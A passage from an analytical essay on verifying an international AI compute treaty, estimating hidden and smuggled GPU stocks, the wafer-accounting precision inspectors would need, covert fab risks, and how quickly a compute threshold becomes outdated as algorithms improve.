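The reader also said that GPUs mostly break after about five years. If 20% of a hidden stock of 100,000 failed each year, about 10,700 would be left after a decade; at 5% a year, about 60,000 would be left. To keep the stock at 100,000 with a 20% failure rate, the project would need 20,000 new H100e a year, which would take 430 leading-edge wafers or 2,700 wafers at 7 nm. So after a real dismantling, a hidden stock would be dangerous for only a few years unless its owner also had a hidden fab, though quite a small one would be enough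 to replace the failed GPUs.

### Subtracting the chips that are already hidden

If hidden chips and undeclared production add up, every hidden chip reduces the undeclared production a treaty can allow. Smuggling to China is the best-studied source of hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is enough chips for four and a half reference clusters, or about 14,000 leading-edge wafers, and is roughly a third of China's total computing power.

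Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It first listed diversions publicly alleged in indictments and news investigations, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. Its median assumption was that authorities and journalists had detected a quarter of the trade. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

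The second estimate started from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sold in a year, generally between about 200 and 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who had arranged their own smuggling. The median was about 700,000 chips. The final figure combines both estimates, with more weight on the one based on diversion cases because indictments give specific quantities.

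Both halves of the estimate are weak. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. The Megaspeed figure comes from journalists who compared the chips the company had imported with those Nvidia found in its data centres. The detection rate is mostly a guess, informed by comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI gives its range as 10–80% in one place and 10–60% in another.

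Two earlier estimates broadly agree. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. But Zakaria built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's market estimate is partly based on the same model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

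The next table shows how much undeclared production would still be tolerable under three thresholds, if all the smuggled chips counted against them.

| Hidden computing power that defeats the treaty | Room left if smugglers moved 290,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e | 1.6 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146,000 H100e (reference cluster) | none | none | none |
| 500,000 H100e | 4,500 wafers | none | none |
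| 1.5 million H100e | 26,000 wafers | 18,000 wafers | none |

Even the lowest estimate is twice the strictest threshold. This comparison overstates the problem because the chips belong to many owners. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A state would have to gather the chips before it could train anything large. Buying smuggled chips is also legal in China, so many owners might be willing to register them. The million untraced chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate may include some of these smuggled chips, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

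Smuggling is also a benchmark for covert production. Smugglers apparently used shell companies and false paperwork to move 660,000 H100e over 2024 and 2025, an average of 27,500 a month. To match that, a hidden fab would have to start about 590 wafers a month at TSMC's yields, or nearly 3,800 at SMIC's. Until a treaty closed off smuggling, a state that wanted hidden chips would probably try that first.

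### What would inspectors have to count?

A 1% error at a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would hide 2,400 wafers a year. At 80% die yield, those wafers could make about 112,000 H100s, enough to finish the reference run in 131 days. At SMIC's 7 nm yields, they would make only 17,500 H100-equivalents.

Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at such plants, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities (a significant quantity is roughly the amount needed to make one bomb).

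Inspectors at a fab would keep a similar balance sheet. Over a year, the wafers unaccounted for are

missing = opening stock + starts − finished − scrapped − closing stock

Suppose the error in this sum is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm will have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it is at least 3.3σ. The table shows how accurate the balance would have to be at the 20,000 wspm fab.

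| Loss that inspectors must detect | Wafers | Largest acceptable σ | Share of yearly starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 215 | 65 wafers | 0.03% |
| Reference cluster | 3,100 | 940 wafers | 0.4% |
| 500,000 H100e | 10,700 | 3,250 wafers | 1.4% |

If σ were 1%, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 7,900 wafers, enough for 370,000 H100s.

Wafers are much easier to count than plutonium, which passes through a reprocessing plant dissolved in acid. A wafer is a solid object that usually carries an identifying mark, so a count could in principle be exact. Ambiguity arises because fabs scrap some wafers, run others as tests, and hold tens of thousands in process at any time. Inspectors would need to see scrapped wafers destroyed and to treat test wafers like any others.

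Misreported die yield is a bigger loophole, because a fab could declare every wafer and still hide chips by reporting good dies as defective. Each percentage point of yield equals 0.6 dies on an H100 wafer. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the four largest American designers used 370,000 to 400,000 wafers for AI chips in 2025. If those had all been H100 wafers, overstating the failure rate by one percentage point would have hidden more than 200,000 H100s. Outsiders could not detect this from a published yield, since even informed estimates for large dies range from 40% to 70%.

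Inspectors would therefore have to count dies as well as wafers. They could match each die's test result to its position on the wafer, retest a random sample of the rejects, and watch the fab crush the rest. They would also have to follow the good dies through packaging, where the scarcer memory stacks and packaging wafers provide a second check. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin physical monitoring of fabs within a year, using cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. They also suggest testing a few random chips to confirm that a fab is making the design it declared.

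Checking what leaves a fab would be harder than checking what leaves a missile plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at certain plants could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a missile. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that hold 25 each. The 3,100 wafers for the reference cluster would fill 124 carriers, which a state could take out a few at a time.

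Inspections may be affordable. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting the chips in data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. But those calculations cover only data centres, and a fab that handles hundreds of thousands of wafers a year could be more expensive to monitor.

### Covert fabs or hidden data centres?

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres are a greater weakness in a treaty than covert fabs. They argue that tracking chips from the fab onwards can catch violations of any size, because inspectors follow each chip individually, while searching for data centres stops working below about 10,000 H100e. For the tracking approach they cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, among others. They expect covert fabs to become feasible eventually, as dangerous models come to need less computing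 power, but think such a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

Astral Codex Ten ranks the problems the same way, calling controlling the chip supply "easy" and finding existing chips "only slightly harder". Scher and colleagues put more weight on production and would require any plant that nobody can track to stop making AI chips. The reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain would go further.

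Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on halting untracked production, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They treat the supply problem as solvable if states impose these controls. Scher and Thiergart likewise call a covert supply chain very difficult to build, and think that international rules and a whistleblower programme might be enough to detect one. All of them agree that a secret fab would be hard to build, but they differ on how far a treaty can depend on that difficulty.

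The claim that a fab is always easier to find than its data centres is doubtful for large clusters. It is surely right for very small ones, since 16 H100s fit in two servers and no fab is that small. But the reference cluster would need 22 separate sites to keep each below 10 MW, while a single line starting 1,000 wafers a month could supply all of them with about three months of starts. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves list fabs among the industrial sites whose steady power use makes a data centre hard to pick out. Those sites would also make a secret fab hard to pick out. Its equipment suppliers and engineers would be more likely to reveal it than images taken from above.

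This suggests that the hard part is getting an advanced process to work at all, and that volume hardly matters. The wafer counts support this for a state that starts with nothing. At 60% die yield, and allowing for failed chips and the half-year before the first ones are ready, 59 wafers a month would be enough to accumulate 100,000 H100e in five years. Even the smallest workable line could probably start far more wafers than that. Controls on machines and expertise would therefore constrain such a state far more than a limit on the number of wafers.

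China shows that this barrier can slow a country down a lot but can still be crossed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that manufacturing bottlenecks held China to 1–4% of US AI chip production in 2025 and will hold it to 1–2% in 2026. That is a severe shortage relative to the US, but if American designers' output in 2025 was about 14 million H100e, China still made 140,000 to 560,000, enough for one to four reference clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, enough for six. Export controls may have kept China from competing at scale, but to keep it below an absolute threshold, they would have to reduce its output much further.

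A secret producer would need high-bandwidth memory as well as logic chips. It could run short of memory, as Patel and colleagues forecast for Huawei, unless it learned to make its own or stockpiled enough before the treaty came into force. The reference cluster of 146,000 H100s needs 750,000 stacks, including those lost in packaging, which is about a tenth of what China bought in the last month before the American controls took effect.

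The difficulty of the process would not stop a state that already hosts an advanced fab from making undeclared wafers. Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China all have working lines. The 1% problem is most serious there, because their trading partners would have to rely on the accounts to detect undeclared output.

Older processes also weaken the argument. A mature 12 nm line could make enough chips for the reference cluster from about 14,000 wafers, if its owner had a modern chip design and could supply the extra electricity. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this by defining advanced chips as any made at 28 nm or better. But their draft monitors only plants that make AI chips or might do so, and it lets member states freely trade the equipment used to make other advanced chips. A fab that bought its equipment to make car chips would escape monitoring unless inspectors decided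 that it could also make accelerators.

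## How quickly does such a threshold go out of date?

A threshold of 3,100 wafers could be wrong by a factor of more than 20 within three years, in either direction. At the most widely quoted rates, a state would need about 176,000 wafers after three years to match the largest training runs at that time, because leading developers keep building bigger clusters. It would need only about 115 to train a model as capable as Grok 4, the model behind the reference run, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation.

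### Matching the frontier

If the compute of the largest runs grows g-fold a year, and the computing power made from one wafer grows h-fold, then after t years the frontier cluster takes

W = 3,100 × (g / h)^t

Epoch AI estimates that g has been about 5 since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate and projects that, if it continued until 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's.

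Figures for h are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite the closest one, an estimate that computing power per dollar of hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year. Nvidia's chips fit that rate, with computing power per wafer growing 1.25- to 1.4-fold a year between 2017 and 2026. At 60% die yield, a wafer of V100s in 2017 carried about 4.4 H100e. A wafer of Rubins in 2026 carries 32 H100e if it gives only 6.4 chips, as Chiam and colleagues estimate, or about 88 by the standard wafer formula.

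The table uses h = 1.3 and keeps the run at 100 days.

| Growth of frontier compute | Basis | Wafers after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year | Nesov's guess for a planned Anthropic run | 5,000 | 8,100 | 13,000 |
| 3.5-fold a year | a forecast from May 2025 | 8,300 | 22,500 | 60,000 |
| 5-fold a year | Epoch AI's trend | 11,900 | 46,000 | 176,000 |

The middle row comes from the Alignment Forum post *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), which predicted that growth would slow to about 3.5-fold a year, or possibly much less. The public record since then supports a slowdown. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and was still the largest known run a year later. If growth had continued at fivefold a year, the largest run by then would have used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's postponed run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, which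 would be three times Grok 4's compute after 18 months. Developers may have trained larger models without saying so.

Part of the historical growth also came from longer runs, which need no extra chips. If run times keep growing 1.4-fold a year, the last figure in the table falls from 176,000 wafers to 64,000. The run would then last about nine months, close to the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, so this saving cannot continue much longer.

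Rising spending is the main reason such a threshold goes out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that spending on hardware for the largest run has grown about threefold a year. If a dollar keeps buying the same number of wafers, the largest run would need 84,000 wafers after three years. The paper's scenarios for a training cluster by 2030 range from $30 billion (conservative) to $200 billion (median) to $1 trillion (aggressive), so the wafer count depends heavily on how much investors are willing to spend.

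Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (61 to 528 across its scenarios). A regulator who wanted to supervise only a few models would have to keep raising the threshold. A treaty that bans large runs would have to keep lowering its limit, because the runs it still allows become more capable.

### Getting the same model from less compute

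If the compute needed for a given capability falls a-fold each year, the count becomes

W = 3,100 / a^t

The usual value of a is 3, which means the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. This value comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart use it to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

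At that rate, 3,100 wafers become 1,030 after one year, 340 after two and 115 after three. By the third year, the training run takes 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 took, and the cluster needs 5,400 H100s. That cluster would draw about 8 MW, so it could fit in a single building that satellites might miss, whereas the original cluster needed 22 such sites. A producer with SMIC's yields would need 740 wafers instead of 20,000. If a secret producer's chips also improved 1.3-fold a year, the leading-edge count would fall from 115 to 52 wafers.

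The threefold rate is now two years old, and its method has a weakness. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to hundreds of language models, relating each model's error to its size and training data, and let the same size and data count for more in later years. But later models also used more compute. If some methods work better at large scale, the fit can attribute gains from using more compute to the passage of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a correction by Whitfill that may cut the total gain from 2012 to 2023 by about a factor of ten, from 22,000-fold (2.5-fold a year) to about 2,200-fold (twofold a year).

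Gundlach and colleagues also tested the gains directly. They took a small modern language model, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains. Including gains reported in the literature, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

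They attributed most of the rest to how gains change with scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these tests had 29 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested range.

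The small-scale figure of 1.5-fold matters less for a treaty than it seems to, because 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP is still a very large run. The finding that two one-off changes produced most of the historical gain is more relevant, because it means the old rate may not continue. A LessWrong comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that Gundlach's experiments left out most of the methods in recent open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It lists new ways of dividing a model into specialised parts, compressing its memory and stabilising its training. Gundlach and colleagues did allow a factor of two, taken from the literature, for dividing models into specialised parts, but they made no allowance for most of the other methods.

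They also excluded better training data from their totals because the estimates were too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest that this was a large omission. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) They paired each year's best open training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with every year's best open dataset, trained small models on each pair and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text.

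A rough comparison of frontier models suggests a faster fall. Anthropic disclosed that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They are surely at least as capable as Grok 4, which took five times as much no more than 17 months earlier. That implies a fall of at least 3.1-fold a year. But the models come from different companies, and xAI may simply have used its compute less efficiently.

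Differences between companies complicate every estimate of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one capability scale and looks for later models that match earlier ones with less compute. A companion measure, the yearly gain in capability at a fixed compute budget, ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

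| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Wafers after 3 years | Years until the cluster draws under 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale limit | 920 | 7.6 |
| 2-fold | Ho and colleagues after Whitfill's correction | 390 | 4.5 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, as Scher and Thiergart use it | 115 | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | illustration of much faster research | 3 | 1.3 |

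Threefold is a sensible rate for planning, but the true rate could be higher, because most of these measurements cover only pretraining, and reinforcement learning has recently added a lot of capability.

### Has the fall become faster in 2026?

OpenAI's published losses might seem to show that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyses 13 OpenAI models tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. METR's range is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary.

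This does not mean compute needs are falling seven times faster. The analysis plots loss against release date, and loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the drop reflects growth in frontier compute, which raises the first wafer count but gives little information about the second.

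A direct test would compare the training compute of two models with the same loss. GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 may be such a pair, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that their losses are similar. If OpenAI published the compute for both, anyone could calculate how much less the later model needed. Mowshowitz also relays a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

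Techkoll reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The break in OpenAI's data is therefore a reason to review a threshold sooner, but it doesn't provide a new value for *a*.

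### Could a treaty slow the fall?

Scher and colleagues' draft tries to slow progress by banning research that advances AI toward superintelligence or undermines verification. It relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to enforce the ban. If the ban halved the pace of progress, the threshold after three years would be about 600 wafers instead of 115.

However, methods can leak, and a secret project can copy them. How much this helps depends on which methods the project lacks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. A secret project that started far behind would need many more wafers than the threshold assumes, but stealing one training recipe could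 in principle close a 61-fold gap, equal to nearly four years of progress at the threefold rate.

The main reason to expect slow progress from a secret project working alone is that experiments also need compute. Final runs take up only about 10–20% of a developer's research spending, so a project with just enough chips for one large run has few to spare for finding better methods. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest slow progress, since the biggest improvements mainly helped developers with large budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model of an extreme case, in which new algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing.

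That paper also gives a reason for doubt. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their budgets were growing. Under a treaty, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that suit small budgets.

Some useful research already takes little compute. The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment each took 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can do in about seven hours at 40% utilisation. That is a thousandth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, and the 16 H100s that anyone could keep unregistered could do more than 50 such runs a day. Limits on compute would not prevent this work, so preventing it would depend on the research ban. Patel and Han also cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by simple trial and error.

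If AI systems do the research, a project with a fixed stock of chips might even improve at an accelerating rate. Tadepalli models this case and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The share ranges from 0% with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which a small project would be short of. Its results therefore do not establish how fast such a project would improve, but negotiators should not assume that it would stop improving.

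### How should negotiators keep the number current?

The next table starts each threshold at 3,100 wafers, or 146,000 H100e, and assumes that the compute needed for a Grok 4-level model falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, such a model needs 5,400 H100e.

| Method | Hidden computing power allowed after 3 years | Multiple of what the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 146,000 H100e | 27 |
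| Scheduled threefold cut each year | 5,400 H100e | 1 |
| Fixed share (0.7%) of declared compute | 5.2 million H100e | about 970 |
| Periodic review | whatever the parties agree | depends on the review |

The third row assumes that the declared stock starts at 20 million H100e and keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. A threshold set as a share of that stock makes sense if the aim is to keep secret projects far behind declared ones, as in *AI 2040*'s Plan A, but it gives no protection against a model that is dangerous regardless of what others have.

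A scheduled cut is easy to verify and needs no new vote, but negotiators have to guess the rate in advance. If they schedule threefold cuts and the true rate is 1.5-fold, the threshold ends up eight times stricter than necessary. That would make it harder to enforce, because inspectors at a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would have to account for wafers to within about 0.015% of yearly starts to reliably detect 115 missing ones, compared with 0.4% to detect 3,100. If negotiators make the opposite mistake, a secret project could have eight times the compute it needs before it exceeded the threshold.

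Frequent enough reviews can correct such errors. At the threefold rate, a threshold is three times too high after a year without revision, 1.7 times after six months and 1.3 times after three. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to the training limits during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. They would require only a few parties to approve a change, so that the agreement can respond quickly. But if the council's two initial members, the United States and China, both had to agree to every cut, either could keep an outdated threshold in place.

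The treaty could avoid that deadlock by scheduling cuts to the threshold that take effect unless the council votes to change them. The threshold could at first fall by a factor of three each year, and the council could slow the cuts if measurements showed slower progress. To make those measurements, the treaty's technical body would need developers to report the training compute and test results of each model, which few now publish.

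The ban that Scher and colleagues propose, at 10^24 FLOP, has more margin because Grok 4's training run was 500 times larger. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a legal run could match Grok 4 after 5.7 years, or after nine years if it falls twofold. Scher and colleagues expect models at their limit to become more capable, "potentially much more", before the agreement takes effect.

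Pachocki proposes limits on loss, which would not need lowering as pretraining methods improve. Developers would agree on levels of loss and not go past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Because loss measures the result of pretraining, a developer with a more efficient method would reach the limit sooner. Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could keep making a model more capable without approaching the limit. Inspectors also cannot measure the loss of a model they do not know exists, so for undeclared chips they would still need a threshold in wafers or H100e.
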